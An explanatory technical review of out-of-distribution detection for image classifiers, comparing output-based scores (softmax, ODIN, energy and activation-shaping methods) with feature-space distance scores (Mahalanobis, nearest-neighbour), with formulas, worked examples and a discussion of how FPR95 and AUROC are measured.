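# Prototype-based embeddings compared with softmax and energy scores for detecting unfamiliar inputs

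## The task, the tests and the terms

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether an input belongs to the classes and the kind of data that a machine-learning model learned from. Inputs that belong are in-distribution (ID), or familiar, and all others are out-of-distribution, or unfamiliar. Most research on the task concerns image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. In this research, an unfamiliar input is nearly always a picture of something not on the list. Some detectors compute a warning score from an already trained classifier, for instance from its highest class probability. Others require training the network so that images of each known class gather around a reference point, called a prototype, and unfamiliar images ideally land elsewhere.

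An ordinary classifier cannot decline to label an image. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes from airplane to truck, for which apples and mountains are unfamiliar. A CIFAR-10 classifier shown an apple still returns one of its ten class names. *How to Exploit Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Ming, Sun and colleagues, 2022) points out that confidence on unfamiliar inputs can be abnormally high, so a person or program using the label may not be able to tell that it is meaningless. A detector flags unfamiliar inputs so that the system can withhold its answer or pass the image to someone who can judge it.

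An input counts as unfamiliar here because of its class, not its quality. A blurry photograph of a dog is still familiar if the classifier was trained to recognize dogs, although Zhang and colleagues find that many detectors tend to flag such pictures.

### From an image to a warning score

Most of a classifier is its encoder, which turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers). The encoder's final output is called the penultimate features because only one layer follows it. That last layer computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so class c, with logit f_c, receives exp(f_c) / Σ_j exp(f_j). For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and truck become 67%, 24% and 9%. The probabilities of the known classes always add up to 100%, so softmax assigns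 no probability to "none of these".

Methods that shape the feature space often add a projection head, a small network that maps the penultimate features to a shorter vector (128 numbers in the main experiments of Ming and colleagues). They then divide this vector by its length to get an embedding of length one, which lies on the unit hypersphere, the many-dimensional counterpart of the surface of a ball. These embeddings differ only in direction, and the usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For vectors u and v of length one, the cosine is their dot product and the squared straight-line distance between them is 2 − 2u·v, so ranking neighbours by angle or by distance gives the same order.

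A detector computes one score per image, S(x), and compares it with a threshold λ. Ming and colleagues define their scores so that a high value means familiar, while Zhang and colleagues use the opposite sign, which doesn't affect the results. Developers typically set the threshold so that a large share of familiar images, often 95%, is classified as familiar. This requires only familiar images, which developers already have. Setting the threshold by the share of unfamiliar images caught would require a sample of inputs that nobody has foreseen.

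### What FPR95 and AUROC measure

FPR95 is the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate. Bitterwolf, Mueller and Hein define it in *In or Out?* (2023) as the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass when the decision threshold is set to let 95% of familiar inputs pass, so a lower value is better.

Suppose a detector with an FPR95 of 47% receives 10,000 images, 100 of them unfamiliar. (Ming and colleagues report about that average for CIDER, their prototype-based training method, with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data.) The threshold passes 95% of the 9,900 familiar images and flags the other 5%, producing about 495 false alarms. The detector catches 53 of the unfamiliar images and misses 47, so roughly one in ten of the 548 flagged images is unfamiliar. The 95% setting fixes the number of false alarms regardless of the detector's quality. A detector with an FPR95 of zero would also raise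 about 495, and only about one in six of its alarms would be genuine.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input scores as more familiar than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, with ties counting as half. It does not depend on a single threshold. Random guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

Two methods can have nearly the same AUROC but very different FPR95. Ming and colleagues ran one test with iSUN, a set of scene photographs, as the unfamiliar images. The energy score, which summarises the logits, had an AUROC of 84.5%, and SSD+, which measures distance between embeddings, had 84.1%. Their FPR95 was 66.5% and 80.9% respectively. AUROC averages over all thresholds, whereas FPR95 uses only the threshold that rejects the 5% of familiar images the method scores as most unusual. A method can therefore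 rank images well overall and still do poorly at that threshold.

Small differences in FPR95 may also be noise. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* that the standard error of FPR95 is at most 1/(2√n) for n unfamiliar test images, or about 2 percentage points for 655 images and half a point for 10,000. This bound covers only the variation from which test images were sampled, and retraining the same network adds more.

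The meaning of "false positive" depends on which group counts as positive, and researchers have chosen differently. Ming and colleagues count familiar inputs as positive, which gives the FPR95 defined above. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) do the same in *OpenOOD*, the first version of a benchmark that runs many published detectors under one protocol. For version 1.5, Zhang and colleagues switched to counting unfamiliar inputs as positive, citing general practice in machine learning. Under that definition, FPR95 is the share of familiar images flagged when the threshold catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones. In the example above, an FPR95 of 47% would then mean that the detector catches 95 unfamiliar images and raises 4,653 false alarms.

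The OpenOOD v1.5 paper defines FPR95 with unfamiliar inputs as positive, so FPR95 under that definition is not comparable with the FPR95 in the CIDER paper or in any other paper that counts familiar inputs as positive. AUROC is the same whichever group is positive, and the OpenOOD v1.5 paper uses it for its main results.

Confusion between the two versions of FPR95 is widespread. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) names them FPR95-ID and FPR95-OOD, and lists studies that cite one another but switch between the two without explanation. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023) documents the same split. Stating a convention does not always remove the ambiguity. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark of medical images, defines unfamiliar inputs as positive but then describes FPR95 as the rate when 95% of the familiar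 data is correctly classified.

### The image sets, near and far

In nearly all the tests, researchers train a network on one public image set, then mix that set's test images with images from another set that shares none of its classes. The same image sets recur from paper to paper.

| Image set | What it shows | Usual role |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle | Familiar; near-OOD for CIFAR-100 |
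| CIFAR-100 | Photographs of the same size in 100 classes, such as apples and bottles | Familiar; near-OOD for CIFAR-10 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Reduced photographs from 200 ImageNet classes | Near-OOD for both CIFAR sets |
| SVHN | Digits from photographs of house numbers | Far-OOD for both CIFAR sets |
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | Far-OOD for both CIFAR sets |
| Places365 | Indoor and outdoor scenes | Far-OOD for both CIFAR sets |
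| LSUN, iSUN | Scenes, such as rooms and buildings | Unfamiliar images in the CIDER paper's CIFAR tests |
| Textures | Patterned surfaces | Far-OOD for CIFAR and ImageNet |
| ImageNet-1K | Photographs in 1,000 classes, about 1.2 million for training | Familiar |
| ImageNet-200 | 200 of those 1,000 classes | Familiar |
| SSB-hard | 49,000 images in 980 categories from the larger ImageNet-21K | Near-OOD for ImageNet |
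| NINCO | 5,879 images that its makers checked by hand for ImageNet classes | Near-OOD for ImageNet |
| iNaturalist | Wild species; the usual test subset shows plants | Far-OOD for ImageNet |
| OpenImage-O | Varied photographs from the Open Images collection | Far-OOD for ImageNet |

Near-OOD sets closely resemble the training data, while far-OOD sets clearly differ from it. *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025) separates the two by how similar in meaning the unfamiliar images are to the known classes. Zhang and colleagues do much the same for the CIFAR sets. They treat other objects as near, and digits, patterns and scenes as far because these differ from the training images in low-level statistics as well as in meaning. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 also come from the same parent collection, so incidental differences in how the pictures look do little to help a detector tell them apart.

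Test sets are hard to group by their resemblance to ImageNet, because its 1,000 classes cover so much of the visual world. Zhang and colleagues instead grouped the ImageNet test sets by how well existing detectors did on them, so near-OOD is harder than far-OOD on ImageNet partly by construction. On CIFAR-100, where the grouping is based on content, near-OOD can even be easier. The maximum softmax probability, the simplest score, had an average AUROC of 80.3% on the near sets and 77.8% on the far ones.

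The test sets have faults too. If an "unfamiliar" set contains a few pictures of known classes, a detector is penalised for correctly accepting them. The OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark therefore leaves out 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365. It also excludes certain resized versions of LSUN and Tiny ImageNet because the resizing left visible artefacts that make detection trivial.

Rozumnyi and colleagues found 655 unfamiliar images in ImageNet's own validation set, including a fish called a Denison barb that was labeled "electric ray". These images had passed human checks as members of a known class, so they are about as close to the known classes as near-OOD images can be. With one strong classifier and the best of 21 scores for each test set, FPR95 was 1.2% on iNaturalist plants, 16.9% on NINCO and 65.0% on the new set. *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) likewise describes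 scores computed from already trained classifiers as now highly effective on far-OOD inputs but less effective on near-OOD ones.

### How the network is trained and how it is scored

Every detector combines a training objective, the loss that the network minimises while it learns, with a test-time score, the formula that turns a new image into a number. Post-hoc methods specify only the score and apply it to a finished model without retraining. Training methods change the objective but still need a score, often one that would also work on other networks. *MARVEL* (2026) describes how training-time methods produce more structured features, which help post-hoc detectors separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs.

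Changing only the score can shift results considerably. In tests by Ming and colleagues with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, networks trained with cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, had an average FPR95 over five unfamiliar sets of 83.1% with the maximum softmax probability and 70.7% with energy. SSD+ and KNN+ both use the supervised contrastive loss (SupCon), which pulls embeddings of the same class together and pushes the others away. SSD+ scores an image by Mahalanobis distance, the distance to a class mean scaled by the spread of the training data, and averaged 67.2%. KNN+ uses the distance to the k-th nearest training embedding and averaged 60.2%. CIDER also uses a nearest-neighbour score and averaged 46.9%. It differs from the softmax baseline in both training and score, so comparing it with KNN+ comes closer to isolating the effect of the prototype loss.

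*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) is a larger-scale attempt to separate the effects of the training method from those of the score. The study applies 21 post-hoc scores to 56 models that differ in how they were trained but share the same network design (ResNet-50, a standard one) and the same familiar data (ImageNet).

The case for softmax and energy scores is largely practical, since they need no retraining, add almost no computation at run time, and work with classifiers already in use. Those who prefer distances in feature space object that a classifier's confidence is the wrong measure because it can be high on unfamiliar inputs. Those who train around prototypes agree and add that how well distance works depends on the feature space. Ming and colleagues report that after SupCon training on CIFAR-10, the average angle between familiar and unfamiliar embeddings is only about 30 degrees,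 which they consider too small for reliable separation.

Part of the disagreement between these views is empirical. If the gains come mostly from the score, the special training is extra work for little benefit. If the gains appear only on small images, they matter less in practice. Zhang and colleagues give reason to suspect the latter, since training methods did best on the CIFAR sets, but post-hoc scores on networks with ordinary training did best on ImageNet-1K.

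The deeper disagreement is about where unfamiliar images land. Ming and colleagues hold that they fall between the clusters of known classes, as a fox might fall between cat and dog, so pushing the clusters apart makes them easier to detect. According to *Don't Replace, Complement*, near-OOD inputs lie on the in-distribution manifold, the region that familiar inputs occupy, and activate the features of a known class much as real members of that class do. That claim is about already trained classifiers, not networks trained around prototypes. If it also holds for those networks, widening the gaps between classes will do little to help detect a fox that lands among the dogs.

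## The case for reading the classifier's own outputs: softmax, ODIN and energy scores

A trained classifier computes its logits in the same pass that produces the label, and a warning score can be calculated from them, so adding a detector can take a single extra line of code. In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), which tests detectors on a plant-disease classifier, switching from the maximum softmax probability to the energy score improved detection and required only applying a different formula to the saved model.

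Post-hoc scores can therefore be used where other methods can't, since someone who downloads a released model may have neither its training data nor the hardware to retrain it. Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022), in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that this matters more as models grow, because it becomes harder to retrain them each time a fault appears in use. Accuracy on familiar images doesn't suffer either, because the detector only decides whether to accept an image and doesn't change the classifier's answer for those it accepts.

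The outputs may also be informative because a classifier learns features that tell its classes apart, and an image that lacks those features tends to produce weaker or more evenly matched logits. How well a score detects such images depends on how it combines the logits.

### Maximum softmax probability

The simplest score is the probability of the predicted class:

S_MSP(x) = max_c exp(f_c(x)) / Σ_j exp(f_j(x))

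Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed the maximum softmax probability as a baseline. They acknowledged its weakness, reporting that a handwritten-digit classifier given random noise assigned its chosen digit an average probability of 91%. They attributed this to the exponential function in softmax, which turns modest differences between logits into large differences in probability. If the top class's logit is 3 higher than another's, the top class is about 20 times as probable.

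Detection depends only on the ranking, however. Real digits usually received higher probabilities than the noise, so the AUROC was still 90%. With a CIFAR-10 classifier and photographs of scenes as the unfamiliar images, the scenes received an average probability of 72%, and the AUROC was 95%. These figures slightly overstate performance, because Hendrycks and Gimpel counted only the familiar images that the classifier had labelled correctly. Misclassified images tend to have lower probabilities, so leaving them out makes the two groups easier to separate.

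The same score worked on text. With a model trained to judge film reviews, it separated film reviews from product reviews with an AUROC of 95%. The AUROC was only 61% for a part-of-speech tagger trained on the *Wall Street Journal* and tested on weblogs, which are closer in style to newspaper prose than tweets are. Five years later, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described the baseline as hard to surpass across the board. The survey also concludes from the baseline that, more generally, an image classifier can detect unfamiliar images without a separate model of how probable each image is.

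### ODIN: temperature and a small push

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, kept the softmax and made two changes to how they computed it. Their method, ODIN, first divides every logit by a temperature T:

S(x; T) = max_c exp(f_c(x)/T) / Σ_j exp(f_j(x)/T)

T is 1 in ordinary use. ODIN typically sets it to 1,000, which makes all the probabilities nearly equal. The small differences that remain are still enough to rank images, and they rank them differently. When T is large, exp(−d/T) is close to 1 − d/T. If there are K classes and f_max is the largest logit, the score is therefore approximately

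S(x; T) ≈ 1 / (K − (1/T) Σ_j [f_max(x) − f_j(x)])

When T is large, only the sum of the gaps between the top logit and the others affects the ranking. At T = 1, the classes closest to the top dominate the softmax denominator and the rest hardly count. A photograph of a dog may have dog and cat logits that are close together, which lowers its ordinary softmax score, while its car and truck logits are far below. In one example from Liang and colleagues, an unfamiliar image also had one large logit, but its remaining logits were bunched together. Summing all the gaps can help separate the two images because the dog photograph's low car and truck logits raise its score.

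The other change is to the image. ODIN computes how the score would respond to a change in each pixel, then shifts every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the score:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇_x log S(x; T))

ODIN feeds the altered image x̃ back into the network and uses S(x̃; T) as the warning score. To a first approximation, the shift raises the log of the score by ε times the sum of the absolute gradients. Liang and colleagues found that this sum tends to be larger for familiar images, even when a familiar and an unfamiliar image start with the same score, so the shift moves the two groups' scores apart. ODIN needs the most computation of the three scores because each image requires a backward pass and a second forward pass.

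With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and cropped Tiny ImageNet pictures as the unfamiliar data, ODIN reduced FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3%. Later work has criticized how the researchers chose T and ε. For each unfamiliar set, they held out 1,000 images, tried ten temperatures and 21 values of ε between 0 and 0.004, and kept the pair with the lowest FPR95. They then tested on the rest of that set. A deployed detector has no sample of the unfamiliar inputs it will receive. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) points out that the procedure produces a separate ε for each unfamiliar set, and proposes a way to choose ε without unfamiliar images. Zhang and colleagues list ODIN among the methods tuned on test data, and their benchmark provides validation images from classes that do not appear in the unfamiliar test sets.

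The criticism of ODIN's tuning is fair, but the tuning does not explain most of the reported gain. Liang and colleagues also tuned ODIN on one unfamiliar set and tested it on others. On resized Tiny ImageNet, the softmax baseline had an FPR95 of 40.7%, while ODIN had 7.5% with most tuning sets and 14.9% with the worst. A bigger concern is that several test sets were resized versions of LSUN and Tiny ImageNet, a kind that OpenOOD v1.5 leaves out. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data, ODIN barely reduced FPR95, from 81.8% to 81.4%.

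### Energy

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, dropped the division that turns logits into probabilities. They borrowed the idea of free energy from physics and defined the energy of an image as −T log Σ_j exp(f_j(x)/T). Low energy means familiar, so the score is the negative energy. With T = 1 it is the logarithm of the softmax denominator, or the "log-sum-exp" of the logits:

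S_energy(x) = log Σ_j exp(f_j(x))

The negative energy is a smoothed version of the largest logit, f_max. It lies between f_max and f_max + log K, where K is the number of classes. Liu and colleagues found that raising the temperature made detection worse, so there are no settings to tune.

The relation to softmax takes two lines. The first is the softmax formula for the top class:

max_c p(c | x) = exp(f_max) / Σ_j exp(f_j)

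Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction:

log max_c p(c | x) = f_max − log Σ_j exp(f_j) = f_max − S_energy

The log of the softmax score is the largest logit minus the energy score. Liu and colleagues observe that the largest logit and the energy score both tend to be higher for familiar images, and conclude that subtracting one from the other discards useful information. In their example, a CIFAR-10 photograph and a house number from SVHN have softmax scores of 1.0 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11. For CIFAR-10, averaged over six unfamiliar datasets, using energy instead of softmax reduced FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0% but raised AUROC by only one point, from 90.9% to 91.9%.

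The paper also claims, on theoretical grounds, that energy is aligned with the probability density of the data and softmax is not. This is too strong for an ordinary classifier. Suppose a network adds the same number g(x) to every logit for an image x. The probabilities and the cross-entropy loss stay the same, but the energy score rises by g(x). Cross-entropy training therefore leaves the energy partly undetermined. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) accordingly presents the match between energy and density as an ideal. Researchers have observed that familiar images usually score higher in trained networks, but the loss does not guarantee it.

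Class probabilities determine the logits only up to a constant added to every logit, and the energy score depends on that constant. If an online service returns only class probabilities, a user can compute the maximum softmax probability and apply ODIN's temperature scaling, but cannot recover the energy score.

Liu and colleagues also offer a version with extra training, which uses a large collection of web photographs as stand-ins for unfamiliar images. The training penalises the network whenever a familiar image has energy above one limit or a web photograph has energy below another. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the average FPR95 from 33.0% to 3.3%. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* proves that at the optimum of this loss, the energy score is a linear function of the probability that an image came from the familiar data and not from the web collection. The retrained network is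 in effect a classifier of familiar images against web photographs. It can be a very good one, but this version loses the main advantage of post-hoc scoring, which is that it needs no retraining, and it requires a suitable collection of stand-in images.

### Where the scores disagree

These formulas can rank the same outputs differently, as in this example with three sets of logits for a three-class network. The ODIN column gives the average gap between the top logit and the others, which determines ODIN's ranking at high temperature if the image is unaltered.

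| Logits | Maximum softmax probability | ODIN at high temperature (average gap) | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 7, 7 | 0.91 | 3 | 10.1 |
| 4, 1, 1 | 0.91 | 3 | 4.1 |
| 10, 10, 0 | 0.50 | 5 | 10.7 |

The logits (10, 7, 7) and (4, 1, 1) differ by 6 in every position, so they give the same softmax probabilities and the same average gap, but different energy scores. If the weaker set came from an unfamiliar image that only faintly resembles the top class, energy is the only one of the three measures that might detect it.

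The advantage is reversed with (10, 10, 0), where the network responds equally strongly to two classes. Softmax gives this image the lowest score of the three, while energy and the average gap both give it the highest. The low score is appropriate if the image is a fox that looks equally like a cat and a dog, but the high scores are appropriate if it is a blurred photograph of a real dog. None of the scores is better for every input, and which one works best depends on the logits that unfamiliar images produce.

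### High confidence far from the training data

The best-known theoretical objection applies to the network itself and comes from *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018). A network built with ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, divides the input space into a finite number of regions. Within each region, every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

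When an input x is multiplied by a growing number α, the result eventually enters a region that extends to infinity and stays there, because the number of regions is finite. Each logit then changes at a constant rate as α increases. Unless two classes have exactly the same rate, the gap between the top class and the rest grows without limit, and the top class's softmax probability approaches 1. Hein and colleagues prove that this happens for almost every starting input, under a mild condition on the network. Temperature doesn't prevent it, since dividing the gaps by 1,000 only means that α has to be larger. Hein and colleagues add that ODIN's perturbation already moves the input toward higher confidence.

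Liu and colleagues cite this result as a reason to replace softmax with energy, but energy only partly solves the problem. Far out along a line, the energy score is roughly α times the largest slope among the logits. If every logit is falling, the score falls too and the detector flags the input as unfamiliar, but if even one is rising, the score grows without limit and eventually exceeds that of any real photograph.

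Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and so an image cannot be scaled up indefinitely. The theorem also has little bearing on near-OOD images, which are not far from the training data. The 91% average confidence on noise is evidence that overconfidence also occurs within the valid pixel range, but experiments are needed to show how often. The theorem does rule out a general guarantee that softmax confidence falls as inputs move away from the training data. Hein and colleagues prove such a guarantee for radial basis function networks, whose outputs depend on the distance to stored examples and whose probabilities become nearly equal far from all of them.

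### Adjusting the activations before scoring

Researchers who want to keep the finished classifier have responded by correcting its penultimate features. Each number among them is an activation, the output of one unit of the network. Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, found that familiar images produce fairly even activations, while unfamiliar ones tend to cause very large values in a few units. Those spikes pass through the last layer and can raise the logits. ReAct caps every activation at a limit c:

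ā_i = min(a_i, c)

The last layer then computes new logits from the capped activations, and the detector takes their energy score. Sun, Guo and Li set the cap, c, at the 90th percentile of activations on familiar data. They chose that percentile using images of pure noise, without using any real unfamiliar photographs. On ImageNet, this cap reduced the energy score's average FPR95 from 58.4% to 31.4%. A cap at the 65th percentile raised it to 74.6%, which is worse than using no cap. Using the capped activations for classification too lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, but classifying accepted images with the original activations avoids this loss.

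ASH, the method of Djurisic and colleagues, sets most of an image's activations, often the smallest 90%, to zero. One variant leaves the rest unchanged, another gives them all the same positive value, and a third multiplies them by exp(r), where r is the sum of the activations before the removal divided by the sum after it. Unlike ReAct, ASH needs no statistics from the training data. It did better than ReAct in the original tests on ImageNet, but Djurisic and colleagues did not explain why discarding most of the features should help.

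Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement*, argue that removing activations does harm and that all of ASH's benefit comes from the multiplication. Their method, SCALE, computes r as ASH does but keeps every activation and multiplies them all by exp(r). Suppose two images have activations (3, 3, 2, 2) and (5, 4, 1, 0), and r is the total divided by the sum of the two largest. Both totals are 10, so r is 10/6 for the first image and 10/9 for the second, and SCALE multiplies their activations by 5.3 and 3.0 respectively. Evenly spread activations are therefore boosted more than spiky ones, which fits what Sun, Guo and Li had seen. Because all the activations grow by the same factor, the predicted class also stays the same, apart from any effect of the constants that the last layer adds.

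The argument for SCALE assumes that activations follow a bell curve cut off at zero, and that their mean relative to their spread is higher for familiar images. Guglielmo and Masana (2026), in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that the second assumption failed in three of the four main OpenOOD set-ups. In those three, removing activations separated familiar from unfamiliar images better than scaling did over a wide range of settings.

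They also found a more serious problem, which is that ASH and SCALE rely on activations being zero or positive. A final ReLU ensures this, but eight of the ten high-accuracy ImageNet models they list don't have one. If activations can be negative, the sum in the numerator of r may be small or even negative, and the boost no longer measures what it should. On one vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, the scaling version of ASH had an average AUROC of 22.7%, meaning it usually ranked unfamiliar images as more familiar than familiar ones. Plain energy reached 72.4%. *CORE* (2026) also reports that ASH falls to near chance on such a model, and attributes this to transformer features being spread across all units instead of concentrated in a few. Adjusting the activations therefore weakens the claim that post-hoc scores work on any released model. It can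 also require a sample of outliers to choose the settings, which plain energy does not.

### Post-hoc scores in 2025 and 2026

No post-hoc score leads on every network. In Guglielmo and Masana's comparison, SCALE had the highest average AUROC of the activation-adjusting methods on the standard ImageNet ResNet-50. Their own method, RAS, led on the vision transformer and on two recent convolutional networks without a final ReLU. It was also the most consistent overall, though they did not compare it with every newer kind of score.

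RAS keeps the order of an image's activations and discards their sizes. Before deployment, the developer sorts the activations of each image in a sample of familiar images and averages the sorted lists into a reference profile. For a new image, RAS replaces the largest activation with the largest reference value, the second largest with the second largest, and so on. If the profile is (0, 1, 2, 5), activations of (9, 0.1, 0.3, 0.2) become (5, 0, 2, 1). This removes the spike of 9, and the energy score then depends only on the order of the activations. RAS needs no tuning and works with negative activations.

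*Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes several other recent methods that change where the scaling factor comes from. Catalyst and DAVIS use statistics of the activation maps, such as the maximum and the spread, that are lost when the network's final averaging step reduces each channel's map to one number. A 2025 method scales the logits directly and sets negative activations to zero before computing the factor, which prevents the negative sums that break SCALE.

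Other methods leave the features alone and change how the outputs are scored. Generalized entropy, from 2023, adds up p^γ(1 − p)^γ over the most probable classes and reverses the sign, which makes the score sensitive to small departures from certainty. LogitGap, which Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, is the average gap between the largest logit and the others. Its basic form is the quantity that Liang, Li and Srikant derived in 2017 as the high-temperature limit of ODIN. The 2025 paper proves that LogitGap does at least as well as softmax at temperatures above 2(K − 1), where K is the number of classes. For ImageNet this threshold is 1,998, and above it the two scores rank images almost identically.

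The more substantial addition is to average only over the top N logits. Classes unrelated to an image contribute mostly noise, and a network with 1,000 classes has many of them. The method picks N using at most 100 familiar images and artificial outliers made from their features. In tests with CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, the method outperformed softmax, energy and the largest logit alone. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) also selects which logits to use. It puts each ranked logit on a common scale, using its mean and spread in the training data, then adds to the largest logit the others that help separate familiar images from artificial unfamiliar ones.

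The older formulas still appear in the literature alongside these newer ones. In November 2026, *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* listed the main output-based scores as maximum softmax probability, ODIN and energy, together with the newer generalized entropy and LogitGap.

These scores all share a limit that no better formula can remove, because two images with the same logits must receive the same score. Liang and colleagues trained a network on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and tested it on the other 20. An apple, from a familiar class, and a red pepper, from an unfamiliar one, produced very similar logits. ODIN reduced FPR95 in that test only from 84.1% to 81.1%. Images with the same logits may still have different features. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 reduces 512 activations to ten logits, and many changes to the activations leave all ten unchanged. ViM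 is a hybrid score designed to recover some of the lost information. It subtracts a penalty from the energy score for the part of an image's features that lies outside the main directions in which familiar features vary.

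## The case for measuring distance in feature space

Distance-based detectors compare an image's penultimate-layer features with those of the training images. They flag an image if its features are far from those of every training image, regardless of the class probabilities the last layer gives it.

Suppose that along one direction in feature space, cats cluster around −5 and dogs around 5, and the classifier's boundary lies at 0. An image at 50 gets a higher dog probability than any real dog, even though it is 45 units from the dog cluster. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) raised this objection to output-based scores and proposed measuring the distance instead.

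### The Mahalanobis score

Let φ(x) be the penultimate features of image x. The method first averages the features of the N_c training images in each class c:

μ_c = (1/N_c) Σ_{i: y_i = c} φ(x_i)

It then computes a covariance matrix C, which describes how widely the features spread around their class means in each direction. All the classes share one matrix, estimated from all N training images:

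C = (1/N) Σ_i (φ(x_i) − μ_{y_i})(φ(x_i) − μ_{y_i})ᵀ

The score is the negative squared distance to the nearest class mean, after scaling each direction by its spread:

S_Maha(x) = −min_c (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ C⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

The Mahalanobis distance scales each deviation from the mean by the typical deviation in that direction. If features typically deviate by 3 in one direction and 0.5 in another, a deviation of 3 adds 1 to the squared distance in the first direction and 36 in the second. Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal (2021) show in *SSD* why this scaling helps. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data, the directions with the most spread contributed most to the Euclidean distance but separated the two datasets least well.

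The score assumes that the features of each class follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and that every class has the same spread. Lee and colleagues justify this by expanding the squared distance:

φᵀC⁻¹φ − 2μ_cᵀC⁻¹φ + μ_cᵀC⁻¹μ_c

The term φᵀC⁻¹φ is the same for every class, so it cancels when a classifier compares classes. The remaining terms are linear in φ, like a logit, so Gaussian classes with a shared covariance produce exactly the probabilities of a softmax classifier. A softmax classifier can also work well on features that are not Gaussian, so its success doesn't show that the classes are Gaussian. Class probabilities omit the cancelled term, which helps determine whether an image is far from every class.

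The evidence for the Gaussian assumption is mixed. Lee and colleagues found that assigning images to the nearest class mean by this distance was about as accurate as softmax. But *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) reports a statistical test on each class's features that rejected the assumption.

The score needs little memory. For a ResNet-50 with 2,048 features and 1,000 ImageNet classes, the means and the covariance matrix hold about 6 million numbers, or 25 megabytes at four bytes each. Inverting the covariance matrix can be a problem. *Igeood* (2022) notes that it often has no inverse and uses a pseudo-inverse instead, while *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) adds a small constant to the diagonal.

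Lee and colleagues got their best results by combining distances from several layers of the network and shifting the pixels as ODIN does. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the unfamiliar data, these additions reduced FPR95 from 45.5% with distance alone to 3.6%, compared with 67.5% for softmax and 13.5% for ODIN. Lee and colleagues chose the settings using a validation set that included 1,000 images from the unfamiliar set, so the result is open to the same criticism as ODIN's tuning. When they instead tuned on images altered to fool the classifier, FPR95 was 24.2%, still well below ODIN's 59.7% under the same restriction. Most later work uses only features from the penultimate layer.

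### The nearest-neighbour score

Sun and colleagues dropped the Gaussian assumption and compared each new image with individual training images. Their KNN score takes four steps:

1. Divide the penultimate features of every training image by their length, z_i = φ(x_i)/‖φ(x_i)‖, and store the results.
2. Do the same for the new image to get z.
3. Compute the distance ‖z − z_i‖ to every stored vector and sort the distances.
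4. Take the k-th smallest, r_k(z), and use S_KNN(x) = −r_k(z) as the score.

With k = 1, a single odd training image could make an unfamiliar input look familiar. Sun and colleagues chose k by validation, using 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. Averaging the k smallest distances worked about as well as using only the k-th.

The score amounts to an estimate of how densely familiar embeddings fill the space around z. With n training images and m features, a fraction k/n of the embeddings lies within distance r_k, in a region whose size is proportional to r_k^(m−1), so the estimated density is

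p̂(z) = k / (b · n · r_k(z)^(m−1))

where b is a constant. Sun and colleagues prove that a threshold on r_k is equivalent to a threshold on an estimated probability that the input is familiar. The proof assumes that unfamiliar embeddings occur only where familiar ones are rare, which is the very point in dispute for near-OOD images. The density estimate also converges slowly. One term in its error bound is (k/n)^(1/(m−1)), which is 0.99 for their CIFAR-10 network, and halving it would take 2^511 times as many images. The theorem therefore explains little about why the score works with realistic amounts of data, unless the embeddings really vary in far fewer than 512 dimensions.

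KNN needs much more memory than the Mahalanobis score. Storing 2,048 features for each of ImageNet's 1.2 million training images takes about 10 gigabytes. In tests by Sun and colleagues, KNN took 10.3 milliseconds per image, compared with 7.0 for softmax and 35.8 for Mahalanobis. Keeping a random 1% of the training images and reducing k to 10 cut the memory to about 100 megabytes and KNN's time per image to 7.0 milliseconds, while FPR95 stayed at about 54%.

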